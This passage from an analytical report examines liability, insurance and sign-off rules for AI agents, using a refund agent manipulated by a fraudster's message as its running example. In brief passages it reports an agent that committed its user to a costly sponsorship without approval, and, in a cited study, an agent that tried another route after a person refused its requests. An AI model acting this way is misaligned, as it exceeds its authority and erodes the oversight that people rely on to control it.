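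American courts have also had to decide whether an AI agent's actions count as its user's or its developer's. Amazon sued Perplexity under the federal anti-hacking law over an AI agent that used customers' Amazon accounts on their behalf. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the agent "a tool, not a person" and found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). If other courts reasoned the same way, liability for harm would tend to fall on whoever directs the agent, which in the case of refunds is the retailer. But the decision interprets one statute, and another law firm, ZwillGen, stresses that it set no general rule on liability for agents.

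Yao also gives an example in which the user paid without any lawsuit. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay that amount, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

### The employee who approved the refund

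An employer is generally liable for what its employees do at work, so the customer does not need to pursue the person who approved the refund. That employee might lose a bonus or a job.

The traditional exception is for an employee who goes off on private business, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao compares this to an agent that departs from its task without checking with anyone, and would judge such cases partly by the law on defective products, which tends to make the developer liable. A court would read the log of the agent's steps to find when it departed. In the refund fraud, the log would show the agent following instructions until it read the fraudster's message.

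### The vendor and the model maker

Whether the retailer can recover its loss depends mostly on its contract with the vendor. A warranty is a promise about how the software will perform. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from particular events, such as a customer's lawsuit. A cap limits the total the vendor pays, whatever it promised. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report which found that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. That finding is second-hand, and large customers can often negotiate better terms. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that JPMorgan, a bank acting as the seller, leaves the losses its AI agent causes with the customer.

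Suppose the retailer pays the vendor $60,000 a year, the vendor pays the model maker $10,000 of that, and both contracts have a 12-month cap. If the retailer proves that the vendor broke its contract, and the vendor proves the same about the model maker, the $5 million divides as follows.

| Party | Share of the $5 million | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Nothing, apart from delay and trouble | The retailer still owes them their refunds |
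| Approving employee | Nothing | The employer answers for the employee |
| Retailer | $4,940,000 | It recovers only the vendor's cap |
| Vendor | $50,000 | It pays $60,000 and recovers $10,000 |
| Model maker | $10,000 | Its own cap |

The cap weakens the vendor's reason to make the agent safer. If the vendor had only this customer, its expected payout would be $12,000 a year, and on the same curve as before it would spend about $950 on protection. If the same work protected 100 such customers, it would spend about $100,000. The best amount for everyone together would be $990,000, if no one but the vendor could provide the protection.

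If the vendor agreed to pay up to $1 million per customer, it would spend about $437,000 on protection, which is $3,400 more per customer than under the lower cap. Each customer's expected loss would fall from about $91,000 to $22,000. But all 100 customers use the same agent, so one trick might work on all of them in the same week. The vendor would then owe $100 million, and a small vendor that couldn't pay would be judgment-proof.

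Outsiders aren't bound by the contract and may be able to sue the vendor directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued Workday, which sells AI tools for screening applicants, for discrimination. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, the court let the claims proceed on the theory that the vendor could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning a party that legally acts for them. The court has not found Workday liable on that theory.

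### European law on defective products

From December 9, 2026, European law will give some injured people a claim that no contract can cap. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, a date that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected from December 9. Agents put into service earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

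The new directive would not help the customer recover the $600. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It compensates people for financial losses that result from such damage, but not for purely financial losses.

Suppose instead that the agent, while handling a refund, deleted the family photographs a customer had stored with the retailer's printing service. The customer would have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link. If a defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence, the court would presume the defect. The customer could claim the full amount from the vendor as manufacturer or, if the model was defective, from the model maker. The retailer would also count as a manufacturer if it had built the agent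 for its own use, presented itself as the maker by putting its name on it, or substantially modified it. Whoever paid could then claim against the others. A fraudster's part in the damage would not reduce what the liable companies owed the customer.

Manufacturers still have defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence. It would be hard to use if a known kind of attack caused the harm, but easier if the attack was new.

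The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people suing over somebody's fault. It would have let courts presume that the fault caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it foresaw no agreement, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports.

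The withdrawal matters little to the retailer's customers, who can rely on their contracts, but more to a stranger whose stolen identity the fraudster used. The stranger has no contract with the retailer and has suffered no property damage, so they must prove their case under national law using evidence held on the retailer's servers.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

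### Which budget pays

All of these laws make a company pay, but none determines which part of the company bears the cost. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), model providers must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks, and give the people responsible enough money and staff. The code does not apply to retailers, and it covers managing risk but not absorbing losses.

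If the finance department records the $4.94 million as a general loss, customer service pays nothing. Customer service couldn't pay the whole sum if the firm charged it instead. Suppose the unit has $800,000 a year to spend on things other than wages. Even if the firm took it all, the unit would bear 16% of a $5 million fraud and spend $30,000 on oversight. It would also have nothing left to run its phone lines, so the directors would probably take much less. If the unit expects them to take $200,000, its share is 4% and it spends $10,000 on oversight.

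Spreading the charge over ten years would make it affordable, but the later payments would fall on managers who had no part in the decision. It would be better for the unit to pay the first $200,000 of any incident. The unit would then bear the full cost of ordinary mistaken refunds, as the firm wants. For rare large frauds, the firm would still need an annual charge. The $75,000 risk charge described earlier fits within the unit's budget, and it led the unit to spend the full $90,000 on oversight.

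Losses with shared causes are harder to deal with. Suppose the fraud succeeded partly because customer service had stopped checking a weekly sample and partly because engineering had not updated a filter. Each unit could have corrected its own failure for $60,000 a year, and each correction would have cut the firm's expected loss by $100,000. If the firm splits losses equally between the two units, each saves only $50,000 by spending $60,000, so neither corrects its failure.

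The firm could charge the full loss to both units. Each would then save $100,000 by acting, so both would act. A court could not normally make two defendants each pay the full damages, but a finance director can charge both units in full because the money stays in the firm. But engineering would then be paying for losses on an agent whose savings go to customer service, so it would have good reason to refuse to connect any agents. A fixed yearly payment to engineering for each agent it supports would offset that without weakening its reason to update the filter. If either correction alone would have stopped the fraud, the firm should charge only the unit that could have prevented it at the lower cost.

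The directors could also borrow Yao's test and read the log. If the agent stayed within its instructions, customer service, which wrote them, would pay. If it departed from them, engineering would pay or have to recover the money from the vendor. This test is quick, but it can identify what caused the loss without showing why the loss grew so large. A fraudster's message made the refund agent depart from its instructions, so the test points to engineering, even if customer service had allowed larger losses by raising the refund cap the month before.

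### Strict liability or negligence

Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm done by its AI agents even if it was careful, while negligence makes it pay only if it was careless. The two rules lead to the same oversight of each agent if the firm can pay in full and the court knows how much care is enough, but they lead firms to deploy different numbers of agents.

Suppose a refund agent would cause an expected loss of $1 million without oversight, all of it falling on outsiders. A court would require $90,000 of oversight, which would cut the expected loss to $100,000. Under negligence, the retailer spends the $90,000 and owes nothing for the remaining loss. Under strict liability, it spends the same amount on oversight, because that minimises its total cost, but it also pays for the remaining loss. Each agent therefore costs the retailer $90,000 under negligence and $190,000 under strict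 liability.

Suppose the retailer could run up to ten agents, each saving a different amount, from $100,000 to $280,000 a year in steps of $20,000. Under strict liability it runs the five that save $200,000 or more. Under negligence it runs all ten. Each of the extra five costs more than it saves once outsiders' losses are counted, and together they leave the retailer and outsiders $250,000 a year worse off in total. Such overuse under negligence is a standard result in the economics of law, and it matters for agents because adding another one costs so little.

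Negligence is also harder for a court to apply. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that developers and deployers can't fully anticipate what these systems will do, yet a judge would still have to decide what care they should have taken. Under negligence, the retailer would have reason to do the checks that leave a record and rush the others. Strict liability avoids this because the retailer pays whether or not anyone can tell how carefully it checked.

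The argument for negligence is stronger when agents benefit people who don't pay for them. Suppose an agent saves the retailer $150,000 and its customers would value the faster refunds at $60,000. The total benefit of $210,000 exceeds the $190,000 cost, but a strictly liable retailer that couldn't charge for the speed would not run the agent. The Hangzhou court raised a similar concern when it warned that strict liability could hinder innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. Negligence also gives potential victims more reason to protect themselves. A delivery company that connects its own agent to the retailer's can check what it receives, and is more likely to if it would bear some of the loss.

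Strict liability seems the better rule for a firm that takes $600 from a stranger and keeps the savings. A customer can do little to prevent a diverted refund, and the retailer can recover the value of faster service through its prices. The case for strict liability is weaker for open-ended research tools, because their benefits spread widely and their users can check the answers.

Besides liability, rules on platform access could also make agents safer. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models agents that operate inside a customer's account on another company's platform. If customers have an unconditional right to use such agents, the company providing the agent spends too little on safety, because others bear part of the harm. If the platform can refuse any agent, customers and providers invest too little in useful ones. Zhang and Xu propose that platforms must admit agents that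 meet a verifiable standard and may refuse the rest. For the retailer, this rule would cover agents that customers send to claim refunds. The simulations use illustrative numbers, so they show how the rule could work but do not estimate how large the gains would be.

### Making the agent a legal party

Some legal scholars want to hold AI agents themselves accountable. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the first problem is to establish which AI did something. One instruction can start many agents from several companies, and some of those agents no longer exist when someone investigates.

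Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It could own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, so investigators could trace the action to the owners. An AI manager could pass limited permissions to other agents. Since agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, Arbel and colleagues expect the managers to guard the A-corp's assets, share control only with agents that have the same goals, and avoid harm for which the A-corp would owe damages.

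The usual objection is that an agent can't pay. If the refund agent were an A-corp with $50,000, that is the most it could lose to a successful fraud, however much was stolen. At a 20% chance of fraud a year, its expected annual loss would be $10,000, which is too little to justify any spending on oversight under the curve used here. The owners could keep the money saved on oversight and leave customers to claim against an almost empty account. A similar question arose in Roman law about enslaved people who traded with a fund of their own. A creditor could generally recover from the master only up to the value of the fund, unless the master had ordered the deal.

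Arbel and colleagues partly answer this by keeping the owners liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. That amounts to a negligence rule for the owners, with the A-corp's money also available to pay for harm. Requiring the A-corp to hold a minimum level of assets would help too, but the owners would have to provide the money, much as they would under ordinary liability.

The certificate seems useful even if the agent has no legal personhood. The customer, the vendor and the retailer's finance department could use it to identify whose agent sent the $600, and the law could still hold the retailer liable.

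## What insurers charge for, require and exclude

The retailer can recover little of a $5 million refund fraud from its vendor, but it can pay an insurer to cover the loss. Insurance can make the retailer more or less careful with its refund agent, depending on how the insurer sets the premium.

### Flat premiums, deductibles and verified controls

Without insurance, the retailer's best choice is to spend $90,000 a year on oversight, which leaves an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Suppose an insurer offers to cover any refund fraud for a flat premium equal to that loss, $100,000 a year. The retailer no longer gains anything from oversight, so it drops it. The chance of a successful fraud rises from 2% to 20% a year, and the insurer's expected payout rises to $1 million. An insurer that anticipated this would charge $1 million, and the retailer would turn it down.

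The insurer can instead make the retailer pay the first part of any loss, called a deductible. With a deductible of $1.25 million, the retailer bears a quarter of the loss and spends $40,000 on oversight. Or the insurer can inspect the retailer's controls and lower the premium as they improve. If the premium always equals the insurer's expected payout, the retailer pays for its own carelessness through the premium and again spends $90,000 on oversight, even though the insurer covers every fraud.

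| Policy | Oversight | Premium | Retailer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | None | $190,000 |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Deductible of $1.25 million | $40,000 | $150,000 | $240,000 |
| Deductible of $2.5 million | $61,000 | $71,000 | $202,000 |
| Full cover, premium follows verified controls | $90,000 | $100,000 | $190,000 |

The last policy costs no more than going without insurance, and it removes the 2% chance of losing $5 million in a year. Real insurers add a margin for expenses and profit. With a 25% margin, each dollar of expected loss that the retailer avoids saves it $1.25 in premium, so it spends about $102,000 on controls, more than it would uninsured. But the retailer has this incentive only if the insurer can see the controls. If the insurer relies on a questionnaire, the retailer can report weekly checks and skip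 them.

### What ordinary policies now leave out

Most companies already have some insurance against AI mistakes without having asked for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sat in policies that never mention AI. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies agents for insurance. This "silent" cover works like the flat premium, because an insurer that doesn't ask about agents can't charge more for a careless one.

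Insurers are now preparing to exclude harms arising from AI from general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or, for example, defames them. ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording for American insurers, and three of its optional exclusions took effect in January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one removes cover for all these harms when they arise from generative AI. A second removes cover only for defamation and similar harms, and a third applies to injury and damage from a firm's products or finished work. ISO's definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create content or responses, so it covers both a chatbot that drafts emails and an agent that moves money.

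The forms would make little difference to the refund fraud, because general liability insurance doesn't replace money stolen from the policyholder. They would matter if the agent wrongly told other shops that a customer was a thief and the customer sued.

Nobody has published a count of the insurers that use Verisk's AI exclusion forms. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80% of requests. But approval only allows an insurer to use an exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that it was not yet clear how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge extra to cover AI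 instead, since a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It extends to a client's own AI policies and procedures, so it could leave the retailer's directors uninsured if shareholders sued them for failing to supervise the refund agent. As of July, no leading court case had addressed how far such exclusions reach.

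CSIS warns that many businesses will avoid AI they can't insure. But an exclusion is better for oversight than silent cover, because it puts the loss back on the firm that runs the agent. In the refund example, it would raise the firm's oversight spending from nothing to $90,000. However, an exclusion doesn't provide advice on how to spend that money or compensate victims when the firm can't pay.

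### Policies written for agents

Of the new policies, Cowbell's comes closest to meeting the retailer's needs. Cowbell will sell it to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 1, 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it covers incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or is manipulated by an attacker. It may pay for the investigation, customers' claims and stolen money that the business can't recover.

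A policy that pays when a client's own controls fail could weaken the client's reason to maintain them. Cowbell guards against this mainly through underwriting, the process of deciding whom to insure and on what terms. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the underwriters assess how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls govern them. Cowbell's announcement did not state a coverage limit or price.

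Other insurers test the AI system itself. Armilla AI (2026) offers cover of up to $25 million per organisation, and each policy includes an independent certification of the client's system. It covers claims over an agent's wrong decisions or improper use of tools, which would help if customers sued the retailer but might not replace the retailer's own stolen money. The insurer Chaucer combines Armilla's policy with $10 million of cyber cover, with rules set in advance for dividing claims between them. These rules are useful because insurers could treat a prompt injection as either a cyberattack or an agent's mistake. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* gives the example of two agents that swap information about their owners' clients, which could fall under cyber or professional liability insurance.

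ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, got insurance after its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories for AIUC's certificate. The certificate requires new tests every quarter, which suits a product that changes often. Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make clients take particular steps to get certified. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would then see directly how well the oversight worked.

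CSIS puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per client, which is ample for the refund fraud. But none of these companies' announcements included a price, so outsiders can't tell how much a client saves by adding a control. That saving would be the client's incentive to add it.

### Insuring people's ability to catch AI mistakes

An insurer's inspections could also help customers choose between firms. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) considers firms that sell expert work done largely by AI, such as translations or radiology reports. Customers can't tell from a polished report whether anyone at the firm can still catch the machine's mistakes, a skill that fades without practice. A firm that has kept the skill can signal this by promising to pay for errors, because the promise costs it less than it would cost an unskilled rival. The insurer backing the promise can inspect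 training logs, staffing rosters and drills on difficult cases, which customers don't see.

In Bauer's illustrative numbers, the AI fails on a quarter of jobs, and customers can prove 60% of the failures that nobody catches. Skilled staff catch about 84% of failures and unskilled staff 17%. A promise to pay $1,000 for each proven error therefore costs a skilled firm about $24 a job and an unskilled one about $124. The $100 gap makes the promise convincing. If each firm passes 60% of the payments to an insurer that charges both the same premium, the gap shrinks to $40. If the insurer instead bases each premium on the firm's true skill and adds a 25% margin, the gap grows to $115.

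Bauer then works out the widest range of job values over which one such promise can separate skilled firms from unskilled ones. It is proportional to

W + a × q × K,

where W is the money the firm has set aside for claims, K is the insurer's money, q is the chance that an audit reveals the firm's skill, and a is one plus the insurer's margin. If the insurer never audits, q is zero and its money adds nothing to the range, however much it has.

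The insurer has little reason to audit, however. If it charges every firm the average price, it overcharges the skilled ones and pays out only 26 cents in claims for each dollar of their premiums, compared with 80 cents if its audits were perfect. In the model, an insurer acting alone therefore does no auditing, although its clients and their customers would gain from some. In Bauer's example, the best amount of auditing would reveal a firm's skill only about 8% of the time.

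Insurance also reduces the reward for keeping staff skilled, because a skilled firm pays both the insurer's margin and the overcharge. Auditing removes the overcharge, which causes about 90% of this reduction in the example. The example's values are assumed. Bauer also takes the insurer's pricing method as given, whereas an insurer competing for skilled firms might audit to find them. For the refund agent, the equivalent audit would test whether staff can still spot a bad refund after a year of mostly approving good ones.

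### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest precedent. CSIS credits insurers with largely determining companies' security practices, because their questionnaires became the standard checklist. But it also says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify clients' controls.

Trout and colleagues report that insurers eventually agreed on minimum controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Insurers had little leverage to insist on such controls while they were competing hard for customers. Then ransomware attacks surged and premiums jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout and colleagues think earlier requirements might have lessened the surge.

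Cyber insurance also covered only 28% of an insured business's losses in the average breach. This gave insurers less reason to police their clients but limited moral hazard. If the retailer bore the other 72% of its refund agent's losses and paid a flat premium, it would still spend about $75,000 on oversight. The total cost would be only about $2,700 a year higher than with the best amount of oversight.

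None of these figures comes from a comparison of insured firms with similar uninsured ones. Even that comparison could mislead, because careful firms and firms expecting trouble may both be keener to buy cover. Renewal dates would provide a better test. If an insurer began requiring multi-factor authentication in January, clients that renewed then would have to adopt it months before clients that renewed in October, and researchers could compare the two groups' breaches in the months between.

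Older kinds of insurance have more impressive results. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and American anaesthetists pooled confidential claims to learn what had gone wrong. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better monitoring equipment also contributed. Claims pooled from many hospitals can reveal patterns that no single hospital would notice, and claims pooled from many retailers should do the same for refund agents.

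### Should cover be compulsory?

Massachusetts made car liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed. The best argument for requiring insurance for AI agents is that some firms can't pay for the harm they cause. The start-up with $5 million in assets, whose refund agents could cost shops $20 million, spends $90,000 on oversight when $190,000 would be best. If it had to buy full cover at a premium that fell as its controls improved, it would spend the $190,000, and the insurer would pay the shops after a disaster.

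At a flat premium, however, the start-up would spend nothing. The shops would still get their money, but the yearly chance of disaster would rise from 2% to 20%. A law that requires insurance but doesn't ensure that insurers check their clients could therefore make disasters ten times as likely.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a narrow insurance requirement for the developers of the most advanced models. It would cover only catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own together, and would not let a developer rely on an insurer it owns alone. Trout expects a requirement to help less with small risks and harm to a firm's own customers, because market pressure already encourages care in those cases. A broad requirement for every business that uses an AI agent would probably attract cheap policies with few checks, since many buyers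 would want only the certificate.

#### No loss history

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but few involve AI agents. Li adds that agents leave thin records and don't always behave the same way. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, so old claims soon become a poor guide. They suggest basing prices partly on test results.

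Insurers can price risk well even with little data. Early nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor each year, which proved roughly right, while a government report from the period put it at 1 in 20,000. Insurers also learn faster than any one client. The retailer's directors would need 15 years without fraud to be 95% sure that their manager was careful. An insurer with 1,000 similar clients would expect 20 frauds a year if the managers were careful and 200 if they weren't, so it would know within months whether they were.

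#### Many firms, one model

Those 1,000 clients may all run the same model. If their frauds are independent and each would cost $5 million, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and in 99 years out of 100 it pays no more than about $155 million. If one trick works on all of them at once, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays $5 billion in one year out of 50 and nothing in the others. Few insurers could hold $5 billion in reserve, and those that did would have to include the cost in their premiums. The risk is realistic, since three model makers account for more than 80% of the business market.

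Trout and colleagues think the most workable answer for now is to exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model. That would leave the retailer with the risk it can do least about. The insurer and the retailer would also need good logs to tell whether the fault was in the model or in the retailer's settings. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a public backstop for catastrophic losses, like the one for American nuclear power. The case for planning ahead is that insurers abruptly withdrew terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks, and major building projects stalled until the government stepped in. But a backstop would create its own moral hazard, since insurers would have less reason to check for risks the government covers.

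### A premium that customer service never sees

Even a well-priced policy can fail to encourage oversight within the firm, because the finance department usually buys the insurance. Suppose customer service bears a quarter of the refund agent's losses and spends $40,000 on oversight. The retailer then buys full cover at a premium that depends on its controls. Because the insurer pays for every fraud, the firm has no losses to charge to customer service, which stops spending on oversight. The premium rises from $200,000 to $1 million, and finance pays all of it.

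The retailer can avoid this by billing the premium to customer service, which would then spend $90,000. Since one policy may cover all the firm's agents, finance could ask for quotes with and without the refund agent and charge the unit the difference. The unit would then pay a risk charge set by an outside insurer, which loses money if the charge is too low.

An insurer's conditions can work even if the unit that deploys the agent doesn't pay the premium. If the insurer refuses cover unless a person approves every refund above $500, the directors will probably order customer service to comply. The insurer could confirm from the logs that someone approved each refund, but not that they checked it carefully.

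## Required sign-off before an agent is deployed

When an insurer requires a person to approve every large refund, the check happens after the agent has started work. The retailer can also require a sign-off earlier, refusing to let an agent run until a named person has recorded their approval. A firm may require a new sign-off whenever the agent changes. A sign-off can stop a bad agent before anyone loses money, but it also delays good agents, and it can be worthless if the signer is careless or frightened.

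### From application to expiry

Customer service would start by writing down what the refund agent is for, which accounts and tools it can use, the most it can pay out in a day and who in the unit is responsible for it. The unit would attach its test results, its plan for weekly checks and a list of unfixed weaknesses, with a date for fixing each.

Someone outside the unit then compares the application with the agent itself. If the form caps refunds at $500, the checker tries to get the agent to refund $501. The checker also attacks the agent and reads conversations from a small trial, because passing the unit's own tests proves little.

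The signer reads the checker's findings as well as the unit's summary of them, and has to be senior enough to refuse a colleague who is eager to launch. Approving with conditions is often more useful than refusing. For example, the signer might impose a $100 cap for three months, or allow refunds only to the original card.

A refusal should cover what the unit is trying to do as well as the specific request, or the unit may find another way to do it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then tried a different approach. The interviewee could no longer tell whether the agent respected the boundary. A unit could similarly get around a refusal by giving its agent an employee's login after security refused the agent its own account.

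Approval might lapse after a year, or sooner if the unit raises the cap, adds a tool or switches to another model. In May 2026, IMDA updated its guidance with advice on managing changes, because small changes to a complex system can have outsized effects. After each edit to the agent's instructions, the retailer can rerun the tests automatically and go back to the signer if the results get worse, since it can't ask a senior manager to reread everything each time. Its contract also needs to require the vendor to give notice before changing the model.

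### When approval is worth the delay

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between rules set in advance and liability after harm occurs: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone will hold that party to account, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when the people doing something know its risks better than a regulator does. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gave an example in which the harm a party would cause in an accident ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the regulator can't tell the parties apart. The best single rule makes everyone spend about $86 on care, which is right for someone who would cause $55,000 of harm but too much for safer parties and too little for more dangerous ones. A standard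 checklist for all the retailer's agents would have the same fault, because it would be too strict for the agent that answers questions about opening hours and too lax for the one that pays out money.

Rules set in advance work better than penalties afterward when the responsible party couldn't pay or might never have to. The firm could take about $800,000 a year from customer service, but a fraud could cost $5 million. The department's manager may have left by the time the fraud is discovered, and a stranger whose stolen identity the fraudster used may never learn which company was involved.

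Liability costs less to run than required sign-off, because a firm pays for sign-off every time but investigates only after something goes wrong. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) uses the example of restaurant sprinklers. If checking a restaurant's sprinklers costs $500, a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. If a court checks only after a fire, and a restaurant with sprinklers has a 1% chance of one, the expected cost is $5. Suppose a sign-off takes $10,000 of the retailer's staff time each year. Since the refund agent has a 2% yearly chance of a successful fraud, the same money would on average pay for a $500,000 investigation after each fraud, which could go much deeper than any review before launch. But the prospect of an investigation makes the unit careful only if it has enough to lose.

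In the 1983 model, it is usually best to combine liability with a safety rule, and the rule can be less demanding than it would be without liability. If parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best required spending falls from $86 to $70. That rule affects only parties who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of a lawsuit already makes the others spend more. If parties have $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, liability is too weak to help, and the best required spending stays at $86. By the same reasoning, a retailer can keep its sign-off short if it has a working risk charge, but it needs a much stricter one if it never charges units for losses.

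Suppose the refund agent now handles more cases and saves $300,000 a year. With $90,000 of oversight and a residual loss of $100,000, the firm gains $110,000 a year. Without the sign-off, customer service would spend $40,000 on oversight, and the firm would gain only $60,000. A sign-off that makes the unit spend the full $90,000 is therefore worth $50,000 a year before the cost of the review. If the review costs $10,000, the firm still gains more in the first year than it would without the sign-off, as long as approval delays deployment by no more than 18 weeks.

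If the unit had already decided to spend $90,000 because of a risk charge, a six-week wait and a $10,000 review would cost the firm about $23,000 without any benefit. The firm should therefore approve such an agent quickly or skip the sign-off.

Delay also looks worse to the unit than it is for the firm. Customer service bears only a quarter of the losses, so it expects to gain $210,000 a year from the agent, or about $4,000 for each week it runs. With proper oversight, the firm gains about $2,100 a week. The unit may therefore sincerely estimate the cost of waiting at almost twice what the firm loses.

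### What the signer stands to gain or lose

Suppose the head of security must sign off on the refund agent, and the directors blame the signer for frauds but give no credit for savings. If the signer approves the agent, there is a 2% chance each year of a $5 million fraud for which they would be blamed. The signer therefore refuses, because they lose nothing by refusing and the $110,000 the firm would have gained doesn't appear in any account.

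If the signer instead reports to the head of customer service, whose targets depend on the savings, the signer approves the refund agent. That is the right decision, but the same signer would also approve the earlier version, which saved $150,000 but lost the firm money overall.

The ten agents from the discussion of liability save between $100,000 and $280,000 a year, in steps of $20,000, and each has the same risk as the refund agent. The first three signers in the table require $90,000 of oversight, while the last lets each unit spend the $40,000 it prefers.

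| How the signer decides | Agents approved | Firm's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Counts a dollar of gain and a dollar of loss equally | 5 | $250,000 |
| Counts a dollar of loss as $1.25 | 4 | $240,000 |
| Counts a dollar of loss as $2 or more | 0 | $0 |
| Reports to the deploying unit | 10 | −$500,000 |

A signer who is slightly too cautious costs the firm very little. In this example, even a signer who refuses every agent is better for the firm than one who approves every agent, though that depends on which agents are proposed. If all ten agents each saved $300,000, approving them all would gain the firm $600,000 a year, even with thin oversight.

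Judging a signer by results is unfair when losses are rare. A signer who approved exactly the right five agents would still have about a 40% chance of at least one successful fraud within five years, if the frauds were independent. The directors would do better to judge each decision by what the signer knew at the time. They could also record refused agents with their estimated value and let units appeal, so that signers face some consequence for refusing too.

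One sensible arrangement is for the security team to report its findings and for someone responsible for both the agent's savings and its losses, such as the chief operating officer, to sign off. The security team then has no launch target to meet, and the signer has a reason to approve good agents.

### Signatures in government, accounting and banking

US federal agencies already require a similar sign-off for computer systems. Under the Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, a senior official must accept the risk of running a system before it goes live. The official receives the security plan, an assessment of the controls and a list of unfixed weaknesses with deadlines for fixing them. According to NIST's guide, this official typically controls the system's budget or runs the work that depends on it. The official therefore sees both the benefit of the system and the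 cost of protecting it, but may still give little weight to losses to people outside the agency.

The Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on US government employees, let the approvals for many of its computer systems expire. In November 2014 its inspector general reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for approval that year were running without a valid approval, and recommended that the director consider shutting them down. The agency kept them running, and the following April its chief information officer extended the expired approvals. In 2015 the agency disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. The hackers had used a contractor's stolen credentials, so up-to-date approvals might not have stopped them.

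The agency's choice is understandable because it needed the systems. An expiry date has little force if the only penalty is switching off a system that nobody can do without. The retailer could set a smaller, automatic penalty, such as lowering the refund cap to $50 on the day the approval lapses.

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States to personally certify its accounts. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. Many executives responded by asking the managers below them to sign similar statements, which can reveal problems but can also just spread the blame.

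A severe penalty doesn't help much if prosecutors can't prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the certification rule. Five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to their parts in its accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy, who denied knowing about it.

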